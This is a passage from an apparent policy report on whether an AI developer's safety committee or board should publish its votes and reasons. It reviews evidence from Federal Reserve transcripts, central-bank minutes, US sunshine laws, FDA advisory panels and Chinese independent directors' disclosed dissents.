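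The audience explains much of the difference. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable for it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about how people reached their judgment, and has not revealed its own view. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

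A safety committee that publishes its votes can easily meet the condition on timing, because members know the policy before they see any test results. The condition about the audience's view is much harder to meet, because the chief executive may have announced a launch date before the committee convenes, and some of the public may already have decided that the company is reckless. This is another reason for members to file written assessments before management makes its recommendation.

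Researchers distinguish between *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment, and *outcome accountability*, in which they answer only for whether it turned out right. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the subject, experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of process accountability. They worried that people judged on results become anxious and keep investing in failing choices. But most of the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew.

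*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. More than a thousand people spent ten months forecasting world events in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts as news arrived. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither.

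Holding forecasters accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both improved their accuracy. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy alone did better than those held accountable for reasoning alone, and their lead grew over the ten months. But those accountable for reasoning wrote explanations more useful to others, and readers of those explanations made better forecasts. Accountability for both led to better accuracy than accountability for reasoning alone, and to more useful explanations than accountability for accuracy alone.

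Chang and colleagues acknowledge that stricter, looser or better guidelines for reasoning might have changed the comparison. Their forecasters also found out the right answers quickly and often. A safety committee would have far fewer results to be judged on, so people would have to judge it more by its published reasons.

A committee could narrow this gap by recording forecasts alongside its votes. Costa might estimate a 2% chance that the new model will be used in a serious network attack within ninety days, while Dutta might estimate 15%. One release would prove little about either of them, but after twenty, outsiders could start to see whose warnings deserved more attention. A list of yes and no votes would show this much less clearly.

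### What readers conclude from minutes

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested whether people trust a local council more after reading its minutes. *Transparency of local public decision-making*, a conference version of the study, reports that he randomly assigned 156 participants to three groups. The minutes were about a plan to reduce air pollution. One group did not see them, one saw a restricted version, and one saw them in full.

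The published article, *Transparency of public decision-making*, reports that people who had seen more information about the council rated it as less competent than those who had seen none. People who had read the restricted version also rated the council as less honest than those who had read nothing. This second result suggests that organisations could look less honest if they publish a cleaned-up summary than if they publish nothing, although it comes from only about fifty people per group, one council and one topic.

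Later studies also give little support to the idea that openness reliably builds trust. In *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014) found that the effect of transparency depended on what people already knew about the subject and how much they already trusted government. In two survey experiments reported in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told Americans about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act, and found that this awareness had no relation to trust or a slightly negative one.

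*25 Years of Transparency Research* (2017), a wider review by Maria Cucciniello, Gregory Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, similarly found more consistent evidence that openness reduces corruption and improves financial management than that it increases trust.

Publishing the reasons for a decision may do more for trust than publishing the proceedings. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave people descriptions of decisions made by representatives in schools. Decision-makers who met in private gained acceptance by carefully justifying the result afterwards. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only when the members behaved almost ideally, listening to each other and arguing on the merits.

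Few real meetings reach that standard, so this is a good argument for publishing reasons before transcripts. But the experiment measured acceptance, and a persuasive justification can lead people to accept a bad decision.

### When lower trust is a success

Suppose half of all safety committees are careful and half are careless, and people who haven't read any minutes rate every committee 6 out of 10 for trustworthiness. After reading the minutes, people give the careful committees 7 and the careless ones 3. The average rating falls from 6 to 5, but readers are much better at telling which committees deserve their trust.

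A study would find that openness cut trust by half if it used minutes from a careless committee, but a modest gain if it used a careful committee's. Participants in Grimmelikhuijsen's study saw the minutes of only one council, so their lower ratings can't show whether they misjudged a competent council or correctly noticed that it was poorly run. To find out, researchers would have to show people minutes from good and bad committees and measure whether reading them widened the gap between the committees' ratings.

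Readers can misjudge what they see in board papers, which are seldom simple. Grimmelikhuijsen notes in *Linking Transparency Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government* that people can find even simple information hard to process.

Fehrler and Hughes compared the Zurich observers' estimates for experts and ordinary voters who had both voted correctly. Observers who saw only the votes could hardly tell them apart, and on average gave the experts a 48% chance of being experts and the ordinary voters 46%. Observers who had also read the discussion gave the experts 63% and the ordinary voters 40%. The fuller record helped outsiders recognise competence, but the same openness had made voters bluff and stick to their first opinions. An organisation that wanted both candid discussion and a way to recognise competence could keep its discussions private for a few years and use the record later to judge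 who had argued well, but members who expected that would have some reason to bluff.

### Students, delegates and directors

The Zurich students met as strangers and changed partners every round. Directors work together for years, and one who misled a colleague to look clever would probably face consequences at the next meeting, which suggests that the experiment exaggerates how much directors would lie to each other. Directors also know that a court may one day read their emails, so even those who publish nothing seem to have less privacy than the students whose observers saw only a decision.

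Vietnamese delegates had much more at stake than the students, but they answered to a ruling party that decided which subjects the press could cover. A director who annoys a founder may lose her seat and some valuable shares, though she can still find other work and give interviews. Publicity might therefore silence her less than it did the delegates, unless most of her wealth is in the company.

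Working professionals may be a close match for the board members of an AI developer. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Laboratory studies had suggested that accountability makes people concentrate on accurate information, but the professionals sometimes gave more weight to information that was acceptable to the groups they felt answerable to. An AI developer's board has similar divisions, since a director who represents investors and one from safety research may want to impress different audiences.

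Participants in the trust experiments stood in for the general public, but most of the public would never read an AI developer's minutes. They would hear about a split vote from a journalist, a regulator or a rival company, who would know more about the subject than a typical survey respondent and might have reasons to present the vote unfavourably. None of the experiments tested a record relayed this way, and all of them concerned public bodies, not companies.

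AI developers could run a more relevant experiment. Several of them could agree to pick half of their release decisions at random and tell their safety committees in advance that votes and reasons on those decisions would be published after six months. They could then compare the published and unpublished decisions by how many questions members asked, how often members changed their minds and how often they dissented. With only a few major releases per company each year, the trial would need several years to produce a clear answer.

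## Central banks, regulators and legislatures before and after their records opened

No AI developer has yet compared published decisions with unpublished ones, but the US Federal Reserve unintentionally created a similar comparison in 1993. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Seven Washington-based governors, including the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks take part in its meetings. Twelve of these nineteen people vote at any one time. In October 1993, most of the participants learned that the Fed had kept near-verbatim transcripts of their past meetings and that the public would soon be able to read them.

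### The transcripts nobody expected

From the mid-1970s, Fed staff taped the meetings and typed transcripts to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes but kept the transcripts on file, although members believed that no word-for-word record survived.

Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about leaks from the Fed to financial markets, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The House Banking Committee held two hearings on the subject that October. Most FOMC members learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October, while preparing for the second hearing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publishing the debates would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

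The Fed nevertheless agreed within weeks to release the old transcripts, each five years after its meeting. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, instead date the change from November 1993, because members could already anticipate it by then.

Researchers can rarely read what committee members said when they thought no outsider would read it. Here they can compare those meetings with later ones, in which the same people knew that outsiders would read every word. The members did not adopt the change to fix poor discussions, so an existing problem is less likely to explain the results. Four members had heard about the transcripts earlier in 1993, but Hansen and colleagues found that the estimated effects tended to be larger when those four were excluded.

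The comparison still has weaknesses. It has no control case in which the Fed's records stayed closed, and the economy changed over the same period. President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. After 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

### Dissent in the room and dissent in the vote

The transcripts show that members disagreed in discussion much more often than they dissented in votes. For meetings from 1989 to 1997, Meade (2005) recorded whether each member wanted a higher interest rate than Greenspan proposed, a lower one, or the same. According to the summary of her article, *The FOMC*, the rate of official dissent was 7.5%, while the rate of disagreement about the short-term rate during discussion was about 30%. With twelve voters, that is about one official dissent per meeting, compared with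 three or four disagreements in discussion.

Meade points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private votes. Outsiders could therefore see from the Fed's named votes who had voted against a decision, but not most of the people who had doubted it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used data from the transcripts to test whether members also became less willing to disagree aloud, and found that the 1993 change had altered members' incentives to dissent. In their 2004 working paper of the same title, they found the effect in opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next. Hansen and colleagues describe the result as a fall in members' tendency to disagree with the chairman.

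This is direct evidence of the harm Greenspan predicted, because it concerns speech and not only votes. But it compares averages before and after 1993, so a calmer economy could have produced part of the drop. Hansen and colleagues also applied a stricter test to the same record of spoken dissent, comparing newer members with experienced ones. The result pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

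Lacker (2024) reports that Federal Reserve governors almost stopped dissenting in the late 1990s, and that Reserve Bank presidents later dissented less too. But the presidents dissented frequently again during and after the recession of 2007–2009. The Fed had the same transcript rule throughout, so publicity can't have been the only thing keeping formal dissent low.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues wanted to separate the discipline effect (better preparation) from the conformity effect (saying what others expect), which an average combines. Both should be stronger for newcomers, because outsiders are still forming an opinion of a new member but already have one of someone who has spent twenty years at the Fed. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, said that a young, career-minded president with "a family to feed" opposes the governors more gently.

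The researchers followed the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the change, for up to four years before and after it, and asked whether the gap between newer and more experienced members had widened. A recession might have led everyone to quote more figures, but the gap would then have stayed the same. If newcomers' use of figures rose more than veterans' just as the transcripts became public, publicity is a more likely cause.

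They also studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, so better preparation should be easiest to see there. In the second, Greenspan set out the policy he favoured and the others had to respond, which gave them more opportunity to conform.

Counting words, questions and figures was straightforward. To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a program that grouped the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics by which words tended to appear together. They used Meade's data to find the topics that members raised when they disagreed with Greenspan. This let them estimate, from a member's choice of topics, how likely the member was to have voiced no dissent.

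| What they counted | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Extra change for newcomers, economic discussion | Extra change for newcomers, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10% more (weak evidence) | 30% more | No clear change | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 16% fewer | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 29% fewer | No clear change | 52% fewer |
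| Figures quoted | 53% more | 45% more | 48% more | 78% more |

The last two columns compare a newcomer with a colleague who had twenty more years at the Fed. Each percentage is relative to the average before the change.

After 1993, members gave longer speeches and interacted less. In the economic discussion, the change was different for newcomers than for veterans: newcomers brought relatively more data and covered a relatively wider range of topics than before, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics.

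Some of the large percentages reflect small changes in behaviour. The 52% drop in newcomers' questions is about half a question per meeting. The estimated chance that a newcomer voiced no dissent, the most direct measure of conformity, rose by about three percentage points relative to a veteran's. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40.

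They checked their method by repeating the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had. Most of the effects disappeared, as they should have, but newcomers' use of figures in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. This rise was not statistically significant, but it makes the count of figures weaker evidence of discipline than it appears in the table. The share of time that newcomers spent on data-related topics is better evidence, because it rose by 24% relative to veterans after the real change and showed no such rise after the false date.

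To judge whether discipline or conformity mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. A member scored well if colleagues, particularly influential ones, later discussed the same topics. After the records opened, newcomers became more influential relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

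This is the least convincing step in the study. A newcomer who raised only the subjects that everyone was about to discuss would also score well, and newcomers had become more conventional in the policy discussion. The score doesn't measure whether anyone's ideas were right. Hansen and colleagues say their finding doesn't prove that American monetary policy improved. Their evidence that publicity changed how the committee talked is much stronger than their evidence that the change did more good than harm.

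### Disagreement in the minutes

The Fed also publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting. These attribute views to "several" or "most" participants without naming them, so they can record disagreement that did not lead to a dissenting vote. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences between policymakers, often about how many jobs and how much output would be lost by reducing inflation. It attributes the committee's united front largely to the power of the chair.

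Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested whether outsiders can learn anything from this disagreement. They used an existing index of "hidden dissent", whose creators had trained a program to recognise the language of formal dissents and then applied it to the minutes to estimate how much disagreement the vote had not recorded. Ortiz and Rodrigo added the index to a model that forecast American economic growth over the following year from 123 public data series.

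The index reduced the model's forecasting error by 4.1%, or by 5.9% if the model already included a measure of financial conditions. Neither the share of members who formally dissented nor the committee's published growth projections improved the forecasts. Professional forecasters underestimated growth by an average of half a percentage point when hidden disagreement was above its median, and overestimated growth by 0.7 points when disagreement was below the median.

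These gains are modest and depend on some of the researchers' choices. The improvement almost vanished when they applied the same caution to the index as to each of the other 123 series in the model. A different measure of disagreement from the same minutes didn't improve the forecasts. They had also predicted that the index would be most useful in crises, and it was not. They fixed their main tests in advance and reported the ones that failed, so there is less reason to suspect they picked a lucky result. Still, they had only 70 overlapping forecasts from one country.

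Surprisingly, Ortiz and Rodrigo found that disagreement measured from the full transcripts did not improve the forecasts at all, although that measure covered fewer years. If that result holds up, a carefully written summary can be more useful to outsiders than the complete record, perhaps because its drafters leave out passing objections and keep the serious ones. They also found that expressed disagreement fell by almost half after the 1993 change, but they detected no change in what the remaining disagreement indicated about growth.

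At the Fed, then, reasons published without names seem to have contained information that the votes did not. But anonymity is easier to keep among nineteen participants than among the five on the imaginary safety committee, where Dutta's colleagues would recognise her objection immediately.

### London and Frankfurt

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) do the same job as the Fed but publish different records of it.

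| Record | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named votes | With the decision | With the decision | Not published |
| Account of the discussion | After three weeks | With the decision | After about four weeks, without names |
| Transcript | After five years | After eight years, for the decision meeting only | Not published |

The Bank of England's rate-setting committee has nine members, each answerable to Parliament for their own vote. Meade puts their average dissent rate at 17% over a period that began in mid-1998, more than twice the official rate she found at the Fed. In August 2005 the committee voted five to four to cut interest rates, with the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, in the minority. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a short statement under each member's name, which takes the Bank to the fourth of the report's five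 levels, published reasons.

Both banks name their voters, so naming can't explain why members dissent more in London. The difference probably comes from what members expect of each other. The Fed under Greenspan had a strong norm of consensus, while the Bank of England treats a split vote as normal. If an AI developer started publishing named votes without changing how its directors regard dissent, it might therefore get the Fed's pattern, in which most disagreement doesn't appear in the vote.

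In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review whether it should publish transcripts of its Monetary Policy Committee's meetings. The committee then met over two days. Members argued freely about the economy on the first day and mostly read out prepared explanations of their preferred policy on the second. After the review, the Bank committed in August 2015 to publishing transcripts of the second day with an eight-year delay, and none of the first.

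Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it applies publicity where it seems to help. Members who know that historians will read their prepared statements have a reason to make them coherent, and they have done most of their thinking by then, so publication does little to reduce candour. The drawback is that readers will see each member's final position but not who persuaded whom. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, who collected the data on spoken dissent, now expects Warsh to seek more open debate in the Fed's own meetings.

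The ECB began publishing accounts of its policy meetings in 2015. They describe the arguments but don't say who made them or how anyone voted. The governors of the euro countries' national central banks sit on its council and are supposed to act for the euro area as a whole. If the ECB named them, a government could see whether its own governor had backed a rate rise that hurt voters at home. Anonymity protects governors who resist pressure from their governments, but it also prevents outsiders from telling them apart from those who give in.

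Withholding names would give less protection to an AI developer's director who owed her seat to an investor, because the investor could probably find out how she voted anyway.

### Where the conversation goes

All this assumes that the real discussion still happens in the meeting, but Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* that it may not. They predict that committee members who must publish transcripts will settle matters informally beforehand and then present a united front on the record. If every member joins the earlier discussion, the outcome is the same as with a private meeting. If some are missing, the committee decides with less information than it would have had in a private meeting, and the public is typically worse off than under secrecy.

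Swank and colleagues consider the Fed's record after 1993 broadly consistent with this prediction. They rely on Meade's data and on anecdotes, because nobody keeps minutes of informal conversations. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Lacker observed that governors almost stopped dissenting in those years. This fits Meyer's account, because the governors worked in the same building as Greenspan while the presidents were spread across the country. But governors may also have dissented less because Greenspan's reputation had grown and they had come to trust him.

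Hansen and colleagues tested part of this objection. When they removed the other governors from their data and kept Greenspan and the presidents, their main results became stronger. So Greenspan's private visits can't explain why the presidents spoke differently after 1993, although they may have affected what the committee decided.

The first day of the Bank of England's meeting is in effect an official pre-meeting that every member attends. Swank and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is better than leaving members to arrange their own pre-meetings, because everyone hears the debate.

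The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 tries to block private discussion directly. It requires federal agencies run by boards or commissions to announce their meetings in advance and let the public attend, unless one of ten exemptions applies. The rule takes effect when enough members to act for the agency deliberate together on its business. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, two commissioners can therefore discuss a pending decision in private, but three can't. On a three-member commission, two make a quorum, so no two members can discuss it in private.

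In the 1980s, the political scientists David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas studied the law's effects for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They found that agency members had shifted from discussing matters together towards working separately. Commissioners negotiated through their aides and relied on *notation voting*, in which staff circulate a written proposal and each member votes on it without meeting the others. In the 1990s, one of the Conference's committees proposed a trial in which agency members could talk privately if they then published a detailed summary, but Congress didn't enact it.

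Much of this evidence comes from officials who were subject to the law and found it inconvenient. It doesn't measure whether their decisions got worse, and is better evidence that the law changed where people talked. A notation vote still leaves the public a written proposal and a result, but not the discussion that the law was meant to open.

An AI developer would have the same problem if it opened its safety committee's meetings but not the conversations around them. Dutta could try to persuade Costa by phone the night before, and Ames could do the same with Brandt. The published meeting would then contain five prepared speeches. A rule that members must put their reasons in writing is harder to evade this way, because it applies wherever they worked those reasons out.

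### Compromise in state legislatures

In *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Harden and Justin Kirkland found no meaningful evidence that openness made compromise harder in American state legislatures. They were testing legislators' frequent claim that they can't make concessions while voters are watching. Some states exempt the legislature from their sunshine laws, so Harden and Kirkland could compare legislatures that had to meet in the open with those that did not. They looked at signs of failed compromise, such as late budgets.

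This seriously weakens the argument that publicity causes deadlock, which people usually support with anecdotes such as the secrecy of the 1787 Constitutional Convention. Passing a state budget requires hundreds of concessions, so if open meetings did much damage, it should be visible there.

But the result doesn't show that legislators made those concessions in public. They may have bargained in party caucuses, by phone or in the corridor. Swank and colleagues mention Dutch politicians who promise before each election to debate in the open and then go back to bargaining behind closed doors. If legislators can move their bargaining out of public view this easily, openness does little harm to compromise and reveals little about how they reached it. Harden and Kirkland are accordingly sceptical, in their 2022 book on the same laws, *The Illusion of Accountability*, that voters gain much from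 them.

Public concessions also carry different risks for legislators than for the experts on a rate-setting or safety committee. A legislator who makes one may lose some support, but she doesn't look incompetent, as an expert might, because voters already know her party and roughly what she wants.

### Drug panels that vote at the same moment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs. The panels generally debate in public and vote by name, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. In November 2020, one panel considered whether a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members of the panel resigned. As with Axon's drone, the published vote did not stop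 the decision, but doctors and insurers could see how little support it had among the FDA's own advisers.

FDA panel members used to vote aloud in turn, and the agency became concerned that later voters were copying earlier ones. From about 2007 it switched to simultaneous voting, now usually done by pressing a button. An official then reads out each member's vote, and the members explain their reasons.

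Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and each of the five members of the imaginary safety committee reads the evidence correctly 77.5% of the time, the average used earlier. If they vote in turn, the first two follow their own evidence. If those two agree, the third has good reason to ignore her own evidence, because two independent readings outweigh one. The fourth and fifth are in the same position, so all five vote the same way. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third follows her own evidence, as the first did.

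| Result | All vote at once | Vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 92% | 90% |
| The vote is unanimous | 28% | 65% |
| The vote is unanimous and wrong | Less than 0.1% | 5% |

Voting in turn makes the committee only slightly less accurate, but it makes the published record much more misleading. A 5–0 result would be correct 99.8% of the time if the members voted at the same time, but only 92% of the time if they voted in turn. Even members who want only to reach the right answer, and are neither timid nor worried about their reputations, would copy earlier votes.

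The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the FDA's change of procedure to look for this behaviour in real panels, and found evidence that members had followed earlier voters when they voted in turn. This is hard to prove, because a run of identical votes may only mean that the drug was obviously good or bad, and the panels reviewed different drugs before and after the change.

Simultaneous voting can't remove every form of influence. Panel members have usually discussed the drug for hours before they vote, so they have a fair idea of the others' views, and a respected specialist may already have persuaded or intimidated them. But the change cost almost nothing and took no information away from the public. A safety committee could adopt it at its next meeting, and Costa would then have to vote before hearing how Ames, the chair, had voted.

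## Company boards whose dissents or minutes can be studied

Interest-rate setters, legislators and drug advisers serve public bodies, so evidence from companies is more directly relevant to an AI developer's board. That evidence is scarce because few companies let outsiders see how their directors voted. The main exception is China, which requires listed companies to disclose the votes of their independent directors, who have no material business ties to the company and are supposed to protect its outside shareholders.

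### China's disclosure rule

In 2001 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) told listed companies to give at least a third of their board seats to independent directors by mid-2003. These directors had to publish opinions on important decisions, such as executive appointments and large loans to shareholders. None of them published a negative opinion in the first couple of years, according to Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*

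A 2004 disclosure code extended the requirement to votes. Companies must promptly publish the vote's details, the names of any dissenting directors, the subject of the proposal and the directors' opinions. Zhang's *All Relevant Parties Should Be Rational about Independent Directors' Negative Votes* describes a case from April 2016. Two independent directors of China National Chemical Engineering voted against several proposals because they believed that hidden losses on one project had made some of the company's financial figures inaccurate. An AI developer that published Dutta's vote and her complaint about four days of testing would disclose about as much.

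Researchers count both abstentions and votes against as dissent. A proposal passes only if a majority votes for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Regulators also seem to treat the two alike when deciding whom to punish.

By either route, dissent is very rare. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Regulatory Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers 878,193 proposals that Chinese boards considered between 2004 and 2019. At least one director dissented on 2,394 of them, or 0.27%. At that rate, a safety committee that voted on ten releases a year would publish a dissent about once every 37 years. Releasing an AI model is less routine than most board business, so a safety committee would probably disagree more often, but its published votes could still be unanimous for years.

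Chinese directors also have a legal reason to put dissent on record. Under China's Company Law, a director whose objection appears in the minutes may escape liability for an unlawful decision, much as Delaware protects a director who opposes an unlawful dividend. Houwen Du and Jie Wei, two independent directors of Xinjiang Tunhe, resigned in June 2004. The CSRC later punished the company's directors and top executives for a false statement in its annual report, but spared Du because he had objected at board meetings that April. China's record therefore reflects both publicity and legal protection, and publicity alone might produce even less dissent.

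### Which directors dissent

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) is the most detailed study of these votes. It covers the annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2004 to 2012 and identifies 859 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented. The proposals involved 285 companies and 1,126 independent directors. Most dissenters acted alone. About 6% of all independent directors dissented at least once during the period. More than three-quarters of the disputes were about investments and takeovers, deals with related parties, accounting and disclosure, or the choice of directors and executives.

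Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Comparing boards with and without dissent would be misleading, because badly run companies may attract different directors and give them more to object to. On the 721 proposals that split the independent directors, the average director had a 34% chance of dissenting.

| Compared with a colleague voting on the same proposal | Chance of dissenting |
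|---|---|
| Ten years older | 2.8 percentage points lower |
| In a first term | About 5 points lower |
| Much more press coverage (one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| Many more board seats (one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

Younger directors have more of their careers ahead of them, so they gain more from a reputation for standing up to management. But age mattered only among directors who already had a reputation. Among those with press coverage, being ten years older reduced the chance of dissenting by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of about 46%. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve became more cautious under publicity, but these directors could hope to impress other companies.

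Chinese independent directors serve three-year terms and can hold at most two in a row. First-term directors therefore had a reason to please their current company, since management could reward them with reappointment, but it had little to offer directors in their second term. This is a good argument for giving members of an AI safety committee a single long term that the company can't renew.

Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and the chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely. About half of independent directors in the United States are executives at other companies, compared with 14% in this sample, so American boards might dissent even less if they had to publish their votes. Directors who came from the same city or province as a company's leaders, or had studied, served or worked with them, also dissented less.

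*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, is mainly about such ties. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board, and also in the last 60 days before they or the chair departed. An earlier version, Ma and Khanna (2013), reports that 27% of dissents fell in these final periods, which made up 4% of the average director's time on a board. Directors therefore dissented about nine times as often per day in those periods as in the rest of their tenure.

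The causation may partly run the other way, because a serious quarrel can cause a director or a chair to leave. This is a weaker explanation for the finding about the appointing chair, who had already left. That finding suggests that directors hold back out of gratitude or loyalty to whoever appointed them. Anthropic's trust may weaken such loyalty to management by choosing most of the directors itself, although those directors could feel the same loyalty to the trustees.

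Ma and Khanna found that even when directors did dissent, they usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. A rule that requires reasons may therefore produce statements too vague to act on, such as "I have reservations about the testing", rather than specific ones such as "the testers had four days".

### How investors, lenders and regulators responded

Dissent seldom stopped a proposal. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 92% of contested proposals passed, because independent directors were usually a minority and management controlled the agenda. Dissent had its effects through outsiders, who learned something new from it.

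- Newspapers published more than four times as much as usual about the company and the disputed subject in the week of the disclosure, although only about a quarter of the articles mentioned the proposal itself.
- Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6%, relative to the market, over the 21 days around the announcement. They fell by 3.0% to 3.5% at companies with few institutional investors, whose small shareholders had fewer other ways to find out about trouble.
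- Banks made fewer new loans to these companies, relative to their assets, than to similar companies without a dissent.
- The chance that regulators or a stock exchange would sanction the company within a year was about 11 percentage points above the usual 7%.

Other studies found smaller falls in share prices, of 0.97% (Ma and Khanna) and 1.04% over three days (Du and colleagues). Investors evidently treated a director's objection as bad news about the company.

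It is less certain that dissent caused the sanctions. Jiang and colleagues say that a dissent almost always led the CSRC to open an investigation, and in one 2004 case the regulator named the dissent as its reason. But directors may dissent because they see a sanction coming. Either way, an official who read the disclosure would know which company to look at. Disclosure worked because dissents were unusual and a regulator with the power to investigate was reading them.

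The fall in share prices could discourage dissent at AI companies. China's independent directors are not significant shareholders in the companies they oversee, but directors of AI developers may hold valuable shares. If investors sold after every published dissent, a director with shares would lose money by voting no, and her colleagues would have another reason to talk her out of it.

### What dissent does to a career

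The Chinese studies disagree most about whether directors benefit from dissenting.

| Study | Compared with | On the board where they dissented | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Colleagues on the same board | 10.7% left before their term ended, against 7.1% | Gained 0.15 more board seats within three years |
| Du and colleagues | Mostly directors of other companies | 46% were still there after two years, against 58% | Gained fewer new seats, 0.10 on average against 0.16 |
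| Ma and Khanna | Other directors | Not the focus | More likely to leave the market for directors, at an estimated cost of over 10% of annual income |

All the evidence suggests that directors who dissent are penalised on the board where they do so. A study by Juan Ma and Ithai Stern, quoted in Roberto's *Boards of Directors* (2018), found that dissenters were more than twice as likely to be dismissed from that board, and that women who dissented were at greater risk than men. Jiang and colleagues also found that dissent roughly doubled the odds of an early departure, but only younger and less well-known directors faced a clear increase.

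Jiang and colleagues conclude that dissent helps directors win seats at other companies, but Du and colleagues disagree. The choice of comparison may explain much of the difference. Companies where directors dissent tend to be in trouble, and all their directors may find it harder to get new seats. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people who sat on the same board, which makes their result more convincing, but the gain of 0.15 seats is small. The studies also used different records, since Du and colleagues relied on directors' published opinions rather than their votes.

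Du and colleagues' figures are also less bleak than their conclusion. Dissenters were no more likely than other directors to lose the seats they already held at other companies. Investors in those companies may even have welcomed the dissent. After adjusting for other differences, Du and colleagues found that the companies' shares did better when one of their directors objected elsewhere, although the unadjusted difference was small enough to be due to chance. Du and colleagues see a dilemma, because investors value directors who dissent, but controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat.

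Dissent brought directors a clearer benefit when regulators sanctioned their company. About 44% of independent directors at sanctioned companies received some penalty themselves. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting on the related proposals reduced that risk to 31%. One dissent seemed to help the whole board, since regulators tended to treat its independent directors alike if at least one of them had objected.

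Ding and colleagues tested whether the fear of penalties makes directors speak up. They studied directors who had served on a board with someone the regulator later punished for negligence at another company. These directors voted like their colleagues before the punishment, but afterwards they were twice as likely as colleagues without such a link to vote against management. The difference lasted several years and was larger when the two directors had similar professional backgrounds or were of the same sex.

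This is some of the best evidence on why directors dissent, because the punishment happened elsewhere and changed nothing at their own company. It suggests that publishing votes will have more effect if directors also believe that somebody may hold them responsible for approving something carelessly. But dissent doubled from a very low level, and Chinese boards remained almost always unanimous.

### What private minutes show

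Boards with private minutes also rarely vote against management, so the disclosure rule may not explain that unanimity. For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read minutes that eleven companies had written for their own files. The Israeli government held a substantial stake in each company. An early NBER summary of the research, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, gives the sample as nine companies, with 155 full-board meetings and 247 committee meetings held between 2007 and 2009.

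The boards were supervising management rather than making business decisions on 67% of the issues. Management gave them a single option on 99% of issues. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's working paper, boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same research, about 2% of meetings.

These boards failed to vote with the chief executive on only about one issue in thirty, but the minutes show that they were more active than the votes alone suggest. They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these three things. If the three never overlapped on the same issue, boards did one of them on about one issue in five.

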